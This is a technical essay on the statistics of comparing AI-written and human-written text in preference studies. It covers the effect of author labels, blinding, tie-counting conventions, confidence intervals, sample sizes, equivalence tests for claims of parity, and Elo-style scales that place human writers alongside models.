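Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) reports that AI stories scored 6 per cent higher than human stories for quality and 8 per cent higher for engagement. The AI stories' ratings rose by a further 3 per cent when readers believed a person had written them. Human stories also scored higher when they were labelled as human. According to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), readers gave the highest ratings to AI stories they thought were human.

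The evidence about the effect of labels is stronger than the evidence about how AI and human writing compare. Each story appeared under both labels, so only the label can explain a systematic difference between its two sets of ratings. The comparison between AI and human authors depends on three stories by each. More readers would make the ratings of those six stories more precise, but three different human stories might have beaten ChatGPT's.

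These were ratings of single stories, and a 3 per cent difference in ratings can't be reliably converted into a win rate. In a labelled pair, judges would see "human" and "AI" side by side, which could make the label matter more. The label's effect also depends on the judge, because participants with a positive view of AI gave higher ratings to stories labelled as AI.

The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that researchers there tried to weaken the penalty for AI authorship by changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration. None of these changes reliably reduced it. Hiding who wrote each text is therefore a better safeguard than asking judges to be fair.

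Blinding removes the effect of knowing who wrote the text, and some decisions depend on that effect. A publisher that plans to print "written by AI" on the cover needs to know how readers respond to the labelled book, and a blinded win rate will probably overstate how well that book does.

### Why removing names may not hide the author

Judges can often guess who wrote a text from its style. Anand and colleagues ran their length-matched texts through several AI detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote a passage. One detector, Pangram, flagged 98.5 per cent of the texts by models trained to act as assistants, but only 9.2 per cent of the texts by the same models before that training. Matching the length and the opening passage had not hidden the assistants' style from software.

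People are less consistent than the best software at telling human from AI writing, and their success varies with the kind of text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people judged news articles and could not do so reliably. In Google DeepMind's *A moral Turing test* (2026), people identified the author of a justification for a choice more often than chance, but less than 75 per cent of the time.

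The forum answers in *Too Good to Be Real?* were much easier to recognise. Removing the names would not have blinded the judges, who found the AI's answer less human-like in 93.3 per cent of the 134 comparisons. They still preferred it in 60.4 per cent (95 per cent interval 52.0 to 68.3), so in at least 53.7 per cent of comparisons they preferred the answer that seemed less human.

Because the judges answered both questions together, someone who had just picked out the human answer may have felt obliged to reward it, or may have tried to avoid seeming prejudiced against AI. The study can't rule out this priming, so the preference might have been different if nobody had mentioned authorship.

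Evaluators can reduce clues to authorship by giving every text the same formatting and removing phrases such as "as an AI". Rewriting the prose to disguise its author goes too far, because readers can fairly object to phrases that a model overuses.

### Asking judges to guess the author

To test whether blinding worked without priming judges, evaluators should ask about authorship only after each judge has finished every comparison. They should first ask an open question, such as "Who do you think wrote these texts?" In 2024, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* asked a question like this after people had compared human and AI passages about morality. Only seven participants, or 2.5 per cent, suggested AI. Judges today would probably suspect AI more often.

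Next, judges see some of the pairs again and guess which text came from the model. If they are right about half the time, they probably couldn't recognise the model's text. If they are right 80 per cent of the time, blinding failed, although the preferences may still be honest judgements of the writing.

Accuracy well below 50 per cent is also informative. In two further experiments at Villanova, 905 people read a human story and an AI story on the same theme and guessed which was which. About 40 per cent were right in one experiment and 52 per cent in the other. If the participants were split evenly between the two experiments, 40 per cent is more than four standard errors below chance, so something in the stories led those readers to the wrong answer.

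One possible explanation is that people assume the story they prefer is the human one. If 60 per cent preferred the AI story and everyone made that assumption, 40 per cent would name the right author.

Comparing the model's win rate among judges who guessed authorship correctly with its win rate among those who guessed wrongly can mislead. Suppose the model wins 45 per cent of comparisons in the first group and 70 per cent in the second. Prejudice against texts that judges recognised as AI-written might explain the gap, but unprejudiced judges would produce the same pattern if they first decided which text was better and then assumed that a human had written it.

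Evaluators can separate judges' opinions of a text from their opinions of its presumed author by randomly assigning them to see pairs with no labels, true labels or swapped labels. Suppose the model wins 50 per cent of comparisons with true labels and 60 per cent with swapped ones. The labels clearly affect the judges' choices, and judges who saw no labels and had no idea who wrote what should choose the model's text about 55 per cent of the time, midway between the two results. If they chose it only 51 per cent of the time, that would suggest they had recognised the model's writing and marked it down for that reason.

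Swapped labels work only if judges believe them, so this test is weakest when the model's style is most obvious. It also involves deceiving the judges, so evaluators should tell them afterwards. Evaluators should also keep the labelled comparisons out of the main win rate.

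## Counting ties, computing uncertainty and setting the sample size

Suppose judges compare a model's texts with human texts 100 times, and the model wins 30 comparisons, ties 30 and loses 40. Its win rate is 30 per cent if evaluators count ties as losses, 42.9 if they exclude them, 45 if they count each as half a win, and 60 if they count them as wins. All four figures are below parity, because the judges preferred the human texts more often. Even 60 per cent is below parity because, with 30 ties and equal wins and losses, counting ties as wins would give 65 per cent.

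### Four scores from the same judgements

| Convention | Calculation | Model's score | Score at parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wins only | 30 / 100 | 30% | 35% |
| Ties dropped | 30 / 70 | 42.9% | 50% |
| Ties split | (30 + 15) / 100 | 45% | 50% |
| Wins or ties | (30 + 30) / 100 | 60% | 65% |

The last column comes from the tie rate, *t*. Two equal sources share the remaining comparisons evenly, so each wins (1 − *t*)/2 of the total. Adding all the ties gives

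(1 − *t*)/2 + *t* = (1 + *t*)/2

With *t* = 0.3, these formulas give 35 and 65 per cent. Either counting each tie as half a win or dropping ties gives 50 per cent, whatever the tie rate.

"Wins or ties", the measure behind GDPval's headline result, is the easiest of the four to misread, because a score above 50 per cent can be mistaken for a lead. Calculating the same score for the other side shows which is ahead. Here the human texts win or tie 70 per cent of the time, so the model is behind. The score that represents parity also depends on how often judges call ties. Two equal sources each score 55 per cent if judges call ties in 10 per cent of comparisons, and 75 per cent if they call ties in half.

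The preference margin also depends on how ties are counted. With ties split, the model is 5 points below parity, half the gap between its wins and losses. With ties dropped, it is 7.1 points below, because the same gap is divided by 70 comparisons instead of 100.

A hospital study produced nearly the same mix of results. Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, asked 129 emergency eye patients in Croatia to compare a doctor's discharge text with one by GPT-5. GPT-5's text won 43 times and lost 47 times, and 39 patients had no preference. Its score is 33.3 per cent if only wins count, 47.8 if ties are dropped, 48.4 if each tie counts as half a win, and 63.6 if ties count as wins. The doctors also score higher when ties count as wins, at 66.7 per cent.

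Splitting ties is a common choice and a sensible default. Cohere's report *Command A* (2025) splits them in its comparisons of 800 pairs of AI responses. But the number of ties depends partly on the prompts. If a model wins 60 of 100 comparisons on hard prompts and ties all 100 on easy ones, it scores 55 per cent across all the tasks with ties split, but 60 per cent with ties dropped, because only the tasks on which judges saw a difference are then counted.

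Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied ties on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Ties made up 30 to 40 per cent of the votes in their three datasets. They were over a third more likely on the easiest requests, and the increase was similar for the most objective ones. They were hardly more likely when the two models had similar ratings. A high tie rate is therefore weak evidence that two sources are equally good.

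Judges may also choose a tie because both texts are bad. Chatbot Arena has a separate "both are bad" button, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tracked its use on pairs of models that never changed. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent, while the share of ordinary ties held steady. If evaluators counted "both are bad" as a tie, this change alone would raise the parity value of "wins or ties" by 3.9 points. A model could then appear to improve because its judges had become harder to please. Evaluators should record the two kinds of tie separately and publish the raw counts.

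### Confidence intervals for a win rate

If a model wins 56 of 100 independent forced choices, its standard error is

√[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*] = √(0.56 × 0.44 / 100) = 5.0 points

If a model wins 56 of 100 comparisons, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 46 to 66 per cent. People could like the model's text slightly less than human writing, or they could prefer it about two times out of three. If the model wins 560 of 1,000, the interval is about a third as wide, from 53 to 59 per cent, and excludes parity.

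This formula fails when samples are small or win rates are extreme. A model that wins 20 out of 20 comparisons gets a standard error of zero, which implies that its true win rate is certain to be 100 per cent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true score only 92.5 per cent of the time. However, their simulated scores ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. With 100 judgements and a true win rate of 50 per cent, the simple interval contains the true rate 94.3 per cent of the time, so the problem is minor near parity.

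Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or Wilson's, which for a 95 per cent level (*z* = 1.96) is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100 per cent for 20 wins out of 20. For 56 wins out of 100, it hardly differs from the simple interval.

Ties split in half need a different standard error, because each comparison now scores 1, ½ or 0. If *w* is the share of wins and *s* the score with ties split, the formula is

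√[(*w* + *t*/4 − *s*²) / *n*]

If ties count as half a win, the standard error for 30 wins, 30 ties and 40 losses is 4.2 points, and the interval is about 37 to 53 per cent. The formula for wins and losses alone would give a standard error of 5.0 points, which is too large. Dropping the ties increases the human lead but also raises the standard error to 5.9 points, so the model is still 1.2 standard errors below parity and the evidence for a human lead is no stronger.

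### When judgements are not independent

Suppose the 1,000 judgements came from 10 judges who each read the same 100 pairs. If one human text is dreadful, most of the judges will vote against it, and those votes reveal little about the next prompt. The design effect measures how much this repetition inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of judgements per prompt and *r* is the correlation between two judgements of the same prompt. For forced choices labelled "model" or "human", Fleiss' kappa is a reasonable estimate of *r*. If *r* is 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6, so the 1,000 judgements give about as much precision as 217 independent ones. The interval for a 56 per cent win rate widens from 53–59 to about 49–63, which includes 50 per cent.

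Even weak agreement between readers adds uncertainty to the win rate when many people judge each pair. In the study of author imitations, general readers made 1,890 judgements of the fine-tuned models' excerpts, 21 per pair, with a kappa of 0.12. The design effect is 3.4, so these are equivalent to about 556 independent judgements. The interval for the models' 70 per cent win rate would then be about 66 to 74 per cent, compared with 68 to 72 if all the judgements were independent. The wider interval is still well above 50 per cent, so the preference for AI text remains clear.

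The same formula applies to judges, with *m* as the number of judgements each person makes. If 10 judges make 100 judgements each and the correlation within a judge is 0.05, the design effect is 5.95 and the effective sample is 168. Giving these judges more pairs would hardly help, because the effective sample can never exceed the number of judges divided by *r*, which is 200 here. *Command A* used about 65 people for each 800-pair evaluation, or roughly 12 pairs each. With the same correlation, those 800 judgements would give an effective sample of about 510.

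*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how much treating related questions as independent can understate the standard error on tests with answer keys. One reading test asks several questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, about as much as removing nearly nine tenths of the questions would.

Evaluators can allow for repetition by resampling, also called bootstrapping:

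- **Several judges per prompt, few judgements per judge:** draw whole prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeping all the judgements of each one. Calculate the win rate, repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.
- **Many judgements per judge, few per prompt:** draw whole judges in the same way.
- **Both kinds of repetition:** draw prompts and judges separately, and count each judgement once for every combination of its prompt and judge in the draw. A statistical model with a term for each prompt and each judge is an alternative.

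Resampling single judgements would repeat the original mistake of treating them as independent. Resampling judges also works badly when there are only five or six, because so few people can't show how much tastes vary. It is then better to limit the claim to those judges.

Published intervals often ignore differences between reviewers' tastes. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, physicians preferred an AI's one-line summary to a colleague's in 50 cases, preferred the colleague's in 38 and called 11 ties. The study gives a win rate of 56.8 per cent, excluding ties, with an interval of 46.4 to 66.7. Wilson's formula gives exactly that interval for 88 independent choices, so the interval makes no allowance for individual tastes. The study did account for differences between reviewers when it analysed their ratings, and found some noticeably harsher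 than others.

### More prompts or more judges?

For a fixed number of judgements, the design effect is smallest when each prompt is judged only once. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) supports this by showing that system rankings were more stable when *n* documents got one rating each than when half as many got two each.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion, that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible for the same budget. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item on one dataset rose from 40 to 100 after allowing for each rater's habits. The choice of metric may explain the disagreement, because some metrics need an accurate human score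 for every item, whereas a win rate needs only an accurate average.

Cost is a better reason to use several judges per prompt, because each new prompt needs a new human text. If a prompt costs *c* times as much as a judgement, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to use about

*m* = √[*c*(1 − *r*)/*r*]

judges per prompt. With *r* = 0.2 and judgements at $1 each, this gives 4 judges for a $4 news summary and 17 for a $75 piece of fiction. It assumes that there are plenty of judges and that none of them sees many pairs.

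### How many judgements can detect a preference?

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple rule for planning. Near parity, the standard error of *n* forced choices is about 1/(2√*n*). A result must be 1.96 standard errors from 50 per cent to be significant at the 5 per cent level. To detect a real difference 90 per cent of the time, which statisticians call 90 per cent power, the true margin *d* must be another 1.28 standard errors beyond that. So

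*d* = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√*n*), which gives *n* ≈ 2.63 / *d*²

For a true win rate of 56 per cent, *d* is 0.06 and *n* is 731. Because *n* counts only decisive judgements (those with a winner), evaluators need about 1,045 comparisons if 30 per cent end in ties.

| True win rate | Decisive judgements needed |
| --- | --- |
| 52% | 6,575 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 70% | 66 |
| 80% | 30 |

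Detecting a lead over 50 per cent that is half as large requires four times the sample. Small studies also exaggerate the differences they do find. With 100 forced choices, a model needs at least 61 wins for a significant result. If its true win rate is 56 per cent, any study of that size that detects its lead will therefore report a lead of at least 11 percentage points, nearly twice the real 6.

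Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgements. In his example, 50 judgements give a win rate of 56 per cent, which leads to the figure of 731. But the interval around that win rate runs from about 42 to 69 per cent, so the true margin could be zero or three times the estimate. A pilot of this size can reveal a very large difference, but it is too small to distinguish 52 per cent from 58. For close contests, evaluators should base the sample size on the smallest margin that would matter to them.

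Lee applied the rule to pairs of AI models on Chatbot Arena and on MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of prompts:

| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs of models | 34 | 15 |
| Median margin | 32.1 points | 28.5 points |
| Judgements needed at that margin | 26 | 32 |
| Pairs within 10 points of parity | 6 (17.6%) | 3 (20%) |
| Median margin of those close pairs | 7.2 points | 3.7 points |
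| Judgements needed at that margin | 506 | 1,878 |

Most of these contests were lopsided enough that a few dozen judgements could settle them, but the close ones needed hundreds or thousands. The median tie rate was also higher in close contests, at 21.1 per cent compared with 11.4 per cent across all the Arena pairs. This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding about similar ratings, but Lee measured closeness from each pair's own votes, which may be a better guide than the difference between two overall ratings.

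Lee also argues that fixed, carefully chosen prompts like those in MT-Bench make differences easier to detect, because the variance in preferences between prompts was about 1.5 times as high on Chatbot Arena. This evidence is weak. Nearly every Arena prompt had only one judgement for a given pair of models, so the Arena variance also includes disagreement between judges. The medians in the table don't show larger margins on MT-Bench either.

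Concentrating on the prompts that best separate two models rarely helped in Lee's tests. The win rate on those prompts may also differ from the win rate on the requests people actually make.

### Why 50 examples are sometimes enough

In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) found clear preferences from fewer than 100 examples. They hired professional proofreaders to rank summaries by three AI models, using 100 articles from each of three news datasets. They then drew 1,000 random subsets of 50 articles, and the same model came out ahead every time.

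This is compatible with Lee's rule because most of the margins were enormous. With three models and three datasets, there were nine comparisons:

| Winner's rate | Number of comparisons | Decisive judgements needed by Lee's rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1 | 17 |
| 79% | 5 | 32 |
| 68% | 1 | 82 |
| 58% | 1 | 411 |
| 54% | 1 | 1,644 |

In a new sample of 50 independent judgements, the wrong model would come out ahead about a quarter of the time if the true preference rate were 54 per cent, but almost never if it were 79 per cent.

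Shaib and colleagues drew the subsets from the same 100 articles as the full result, so they tested whether part of their sample resembled the whole, not whether another 100 articles would give the same winner. The figures for one dataset also look odd. In one comparison, the subsets of 50 averaged 68 per cent, but random subsets should average close to the full result of 79 per cent.

Fifty examples are therefore enough to choose between a good summariser and a bad one, but far too few for most comparisons near human level, where margins are often below 10 points. Shaib and colleagues left open how many examples it takes to measure the *strength* of a preference, and a claim of parity depends on that measurement.

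### "No significant difference" is not parity

Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* defines parity as the absence of a significant difference, a criterion that is easier to meet with fewer judgements. Suppose people prefer a model's text only 40 per cent of the time. With 20 forced choices, an exact test would find no significant difference from 50 per cent in about 87 per cent of experiments. With 500, that would happen in fewer than 1 per cent.

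In a later study of professional translation, *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), human translators left something out in 1 of 150 segments and the machine in 5. The difference was not significant, which could mean that the two omit text equally often or that 150 segments were too few to reveal a difference.

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes a non-significant result as an absence of evidence for a difference, not evidence that there is none. Samardzic and colleagues, for example, found no significant difference in the eye patients' preferences (*p* = 0.752). The 47.8 per cent share is close to an even split, but the interval around it runs from about 38 to 58 per cent, so the doctors' texts could still have a considerable lead.

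### Testing for parity directly

An equivalence test requires evaluators to show parity rather than assume it. They first choose limits, such as 45 and 55 per cent, within which any difference from 50 per cent would be too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard method, "two one-sided tests". One test checks whether the data rule out a true win rate of 45 per cent or lower, and the other checks whether they rule out 55 per cent or higher. Evaluators can claim parity within the limits only if the data rule out both. At the 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between the limits.

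To plan the sample, suppose that the true win rate is exactly 50 per cent and the evaluators want an 80 per cent chance of success. The 20 per cent chance of failure is shared equally between the two tests, so each may fail 10 per cent of the time. The matching values from the normal distribution are 1.645 for the 5 per cent level and 1.282 for the 10 per cent chance of failure:

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 857 independent forced choices

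Limits of 48 and 52 per cent would require about 5,350 choices. Assuming that the true rate is exactly 50 per cent is also optimistic. If it is 52 per cent, the upper limit in the original test is only 3 points away, and that test needs about 1,715 choices. Showing that the model is *no worse* than people requires testing only the lower limit, which reduces the number to 619 if the true rate is 50 per cent.

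With limits of 45 and 55, the following results lead to different conclusions:

| Model's wins | Win rate | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 437 of 857 | 51.0% | 47.6–54.3% | 48.2–53.8% | Parity within the limits |
| 453 of 857 | 52.9% | 49.5–56.2% | 50.1–55.7% | Undecided |
| 5,150 of 10,000 | 51.5% | 50.5–52.5% | 50.7–52.3% | A real preference, but within the limits |
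| 560 of 1,000 | 56.0% | 52.9–59.1% | 53.4–58.6% | A real preference, possibly beyond the limits |

Under Microsoft's definition, the 453 wins would count as parity. The equivalence test is inconclusive, because the true rate could be above 55 per cent. The 5,150 wins show that a difference can be statistically significant and still be too small to matter.

The limits must reflect how the text will be used. At 45 per cent with no ties, the model loses 11 comparisons for every 9 it wins. A company that sends routine notices might accept that, while a publisher choosing a novelist might not. The limits also depend on how evaluators count ties. If 30 per cent of comparisons are ties, a score 5 points from 50 per cent when ties are split is 7.1 points away when they are dropped, so limits of 45 and 55 per cent are stricter when evaluators drop ties.

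Guessing by judges makes it easier to find parity where there is none, and an equivalence test can't correct for this. Checks on judges therefore matter even more than in a test for a difference.

### The analysis in order

1. **Choose the claim.** Decide whether the evaluation should show that people prefer the model's text, that it is at parity within stated limits, or that it is no worse than human text. Write down the limits, the tie convention and the rules for excluding judges before collecting any judgements.
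2. **Set the sample size.** For a parity test with limits of 45 and 55 per cent, start from 857. If evaluators expect 30 per cent ties and will split them, the lower variance reduces this to 857 × 0.7, or 600. With three judges per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect of 1.4 raises it to 840 judgements, on 280 prompts. Add more if each judge will see many pairs.
3. **Collect the whole sample before testing.** If evaluators test at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, they will find a false difference about 14 per cent of the time instead of 5.
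4. **Count the outcomes.** Publish the numbers of wins, losses, ordinary ties and "both are bad" votes.
5. **Calculate the win rate with ties split.** Give the figure with ties dropped beside it. If the evaluation also reports "wins or ties", print its parity value, (1 + *t*)/2, next to the score.
6. **Calculate the interval.** Resample whole prompts, whole judges or both, according to which of them recur in the data. Use Wilson's interval only for independent judgements without ties.
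7. **Compare the interval with the claim.** For a preference, check whether the 95 per cent interval excludes 50. For parity, check whether the 90 per cent interval lies inside the limits. If neither is true, report the result as undecided and state the smallest margin that the study could reliably have detected.

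## Placing several systems and human writers on one scale

Ten models and one pool of human writers make 55 pairs, and evaluators can rarely test them all. The Bradley–Terry model gives each source a single score and uses these scores to predict the win rate for any pair, including pairs that no judge has compared.

### From win rates to points

If source A has score *s*A and source B has score *s*B, the model predicts that

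P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B))

Equal scores give 50 per cent. Leaderboards usually convert the scores to Elo points, the units of chess ratings, which use powers of 10 and a factor of 400:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Solving for the gap gives the number of points that corresponds to a win rate *w*:

gap = 400 × log10[*w* / (1 − *w*)]

| Win rate | Odds of winning | Elo gap |
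| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 56% | 1.27 | 42 |
| 69% | 2.23 | 139 |
| 95% | 19 | 512 |
| 99% | 99 | 798 |

Going from 50 to 56 per cent takes 42 points, while going from 95 to 99 takes 286.

With more than two sources, the scores usually cannot match every pairwise result exactly. Suppose judges make 100 forced choices for each pair among human texts, model X and model Y. X beats the human texts 60 times, Y beats X 60 times, and Y beats the human texts 65 times. No set of scores fits all three results, because the first two imply that Y should beat the human texts 69 per cent of the time (odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25). The standard method, maximum likelihood, finds the scores at which each source's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. If the human texts are at 0, X gets 60 points and Y gets 119. The predicted win rates are then 58.5 per cent for X against the human texts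 and for Y against X, and 66.5 per cent for Y against the human texts.

### A leaderboard of models has no human level

The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 500 points to every score changes nothing, and researchers have to choose a zero point. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, set one model's score to zero. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) instead sets the model Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000. GPT-5 Chat led that leaderboard with 1,112.6, so people should prefer it to Maverick about 66 per cent of the time, after adjustment for length, formatting and loading time.

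Neither number shows how the models compare with human writers. A human writer could belong at 700 or 1,400 on Scale AI's leaderboard, and another million votes between models wouldn't show which. The leaderboard has to include human texts as a competitor, and judges have to compare them directly with text from at least one of the models.

One such link is enough to place the human texts on the scale, but their position may be poorly estimated. If judges compare them only with model X, and X wins 60 of 100 forced choices, the 95 per cent interval for its win rate runs from 50 to 69 per cent, which puts X between 1 and 140 points above the human texts. This uncertainty carries over to every other model's distance from the human level, however precisely the models are ranked against each other. Comparing the human texts with several models also shows whether the results are consistent with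 one another.

### Predicting one comparison from two others

OpenAI's question-answering model WebGPT won 56 per cent of comparisons with paid demonstrators and 69 per cent with top-voted Reddit answers. On the Elo scale, that puts it 42 points above the demonstrators and 139 above the Reddit answers. The demonstrators should therefore be 97 points above the Reddit answers and beat them about 64 per cent of the time.

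But WebGPT wasn't the fixed reference point that the prediction assumes, because the judges and instructions differed between the two comparisons. If the judges who compared WebGPT with the demonstrators had also compared it with the Reddit answers under the same instructions, and had preferred WebGPT 60 per cent of the time, the prediction for the demonstrators would fall to 54 per cent; had they preferred it 80 per cent of the time, the prediction would rise to 76 per cent.

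Chaining comparisons works better when the conditions stay the same. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. They took pairs of models with at least three opponents in common and compared each pair's head-to-head result with the one implied by those opponents. On the Bradley–Terry model's logarithmic scale, the slope relating the two results was 0.99 for unrelated models, almost exactly the 1 that Bradley–Terry predicts.

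For related models, the predictions were too close to 50 per cent. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against other models predicted only 60.3 per cent. The slope was 1.28 for two versions of the same model. One explanation is that judges compare very similar models on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more consistently. In simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to measure the win rate between related models to within 3 points. Estimates based on votes against other opponents still had an error of 2.5 points, however many votes were used.

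WebGPT learned to write by imitating the demonstrators, so the two may behave like related models on the Arena. If they do, the 56 per cent slightly exaggerates the gap between their scores. Correcting for this would raise the 64 per cent by only about a point, so the change of judges and instructions is the bigger worry. The Arena votes also include no human texts, so only direct comparisons could show that a pool of human writers fits the curve as well as an unrelated model does.

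### When preferences form a circle

Suppose three judges rank a human text and texts by models X and Y for the same prompt:

| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | Human | X | Y |
| Ben | X | Y | Human |
| Carla | Y | Human | X |

The human text beats X by two votes to one, X beats Y by two to one, and Y beats the human text by two to one. The panel's preferences are intransitive, meaning that they don't form a consistent ranking, even though each judge has one.

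If evaluators had compared only the human text with X and X with Y, chaining those results would predict that the human text beats Y 80 per cent of the time, but it actually wins 33 per cent. Fitted to all three results, the Bradley–Terry model gives every text the same score and predicts 50 per cent for each pair, which matches none of the results.

A single judge can also prefer text A to B, B to C and C to A, for instance by judging the first pair on accuracy, the next on style and the last on length. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking a judge's consistency by looking for such circular preferences. Evaluators show the judge all three pairs from a set of three texts, at different times, and count how often the choices are circular. Random guessing produces circular choices in 25 per cent of sets on average, because 2 of the 8 possible outcomes are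 circular.

If three sources are equally good, their measured win rates will still form a circle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) by chance in about a quarter of studies. A circle is therefore convincing only if each of its three win rates is clearly above 50 per cent.

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, point to a circle of preferences on a vision task in Chatbot Arena. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. They say such circles are common in real preference data. But models this close could easily form a circle by chance, and in every dataset they tested, one model still beat all the others.

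For individual people, the available rates of circular choices come mostly from tasks unrelated to writing. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, people put their own motives in order, and 178 of 2,223 sets of three (8 per cent) were circular, all of them produced by about a third of the participants. The rate was 2.6 per cent when people ordered ages, heights and weights, which have a correct order, so some of the 8 per cent are probably slips.

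Researchers disagree about how many of the remaining circular choices reflect real preferences. Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to separate preferences from noise, and concluded that a substantial share of circular choices in two datasets reflected real preferences. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations of transitivity as relatively rare.

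The Arena votes are closer to written text, and circular preferences hardly seem to matter in them. Bakshi and colleagues tried a model that allows such preferences, and it reduced the error in predicting new votes by at most 0.02 per cent. That is good evidence about large crowds comparing AI answers, but a panel of six with strong and opposite tastes, like the freelancers who judged news summaries, could behave quite differently.

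### Human work in the same pool as models

*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) ranked real text from the web alongside 12 text generators, most of them diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. Nine people compared 35-word openings without knowing their source, and the researchers fitted Elo scores to 300 comparisons. The human text came third with 1,555 points, behind two generators with 1,628 and 1,594, though all four model judges ranked it first.

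These results do not establish that people preferred the generators. The 300 comparisons covered 13 sources, so each source appeared in about 46, and a win rate from 46 comparisons has a standard error of around 7 percentage points, or 50 Elo points. The human text's deficit of 73 Elo points is therefore about one standard error of the difference, and Franca and Tong read the human scores only as broad tiers. An opening of 35 words also gives a generator little room to become incoherent. The generators had no prompt to answer, so the comparisons tested whether a fragment reads well.

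Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) anchor their scale to human work much more firmly in *Remote Labor Index*, although most of that work isn't text. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, such as product designs, animations and reports, and gave the same briefs to AI agents. Three people compared each agent's version with the freelancer's, making roughly 700 judgements per agent. Other comparisons were between agents. The freelancers' work is fixed at 1,000 points, and Manus, the best agent at the time, scored 509.

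The 491-point gap between Manus and the freelancers predicts that Manus should win 5.6 per cent of comparisons with them. In the direct test it won or tied 2.5 per cent, and it would have scored lower if ties had counted as half a win. The scale fits one curve to comparisons between agents and comparisons between agents and people, but a half-finished project can beat another agent's worse attempt and cannot beat a finished project. The direct result is therefore the better guide to how the agents compared with people.

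Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, anchor their scale to human texts in another way. In their test, models have to write as, say, an American fashion writer of the 1870s would have. For the harder questions, a model judge compares every possible pair from a set of period passages and several deliberately flawed answers, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the results into a scale for that question. Where a question has more than one authentic passage, the researchers hold one back and score it as if a model had written it. They set the average score of the held-back passages at 0.90.

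Holding back a human text is useful in any such pool because it shows where one falls on the scale under the same procedure. The value 0.90 is a convention, unrelated to a 90 per cent win rate. The scale is also based on the model judge's choices, and six people ranked pairs of answers to validate it.

### When the model nearly always wins

Suppose one model beats human texts 95 per cent of the time and another 99 per cent. They are 286 points apart on the Elo scale, so the stronger should beat the weaker in 84 per cent of direct comparisons. Against human texts, the weaker loses 5 comparisons in 100 and the stronger loses 1. To detect that difference with 90 per cent power, evaluators need about 377 comparisons with human texts for each model, but fewer than 30 if they compare the two models directly.

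Careless judges make this worse. If 5 per cent of judgements are guesses, the observed win rates become 92.8 and 96.6 per cent, and the gap between the models shrinks from 286 points to 136. When win rates are this close to 100 per cent, many of the recorded losses are judges' mistakes.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much a lopsided baseline harms a ranking. Using only models as judges, they ranked 22 models by comparing each with a single baseline model, and repeated this with every model as the baseline. When the baseline was o3, the strongest of the 22, it beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts could not help rank the other models.

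The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from comparing all pairs, where 1 means an identical order. With Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, as the baseline, the correlation was 0.96. Very weak baselines also produced poor rankings, and a human text that every model beats is a weak baseline.

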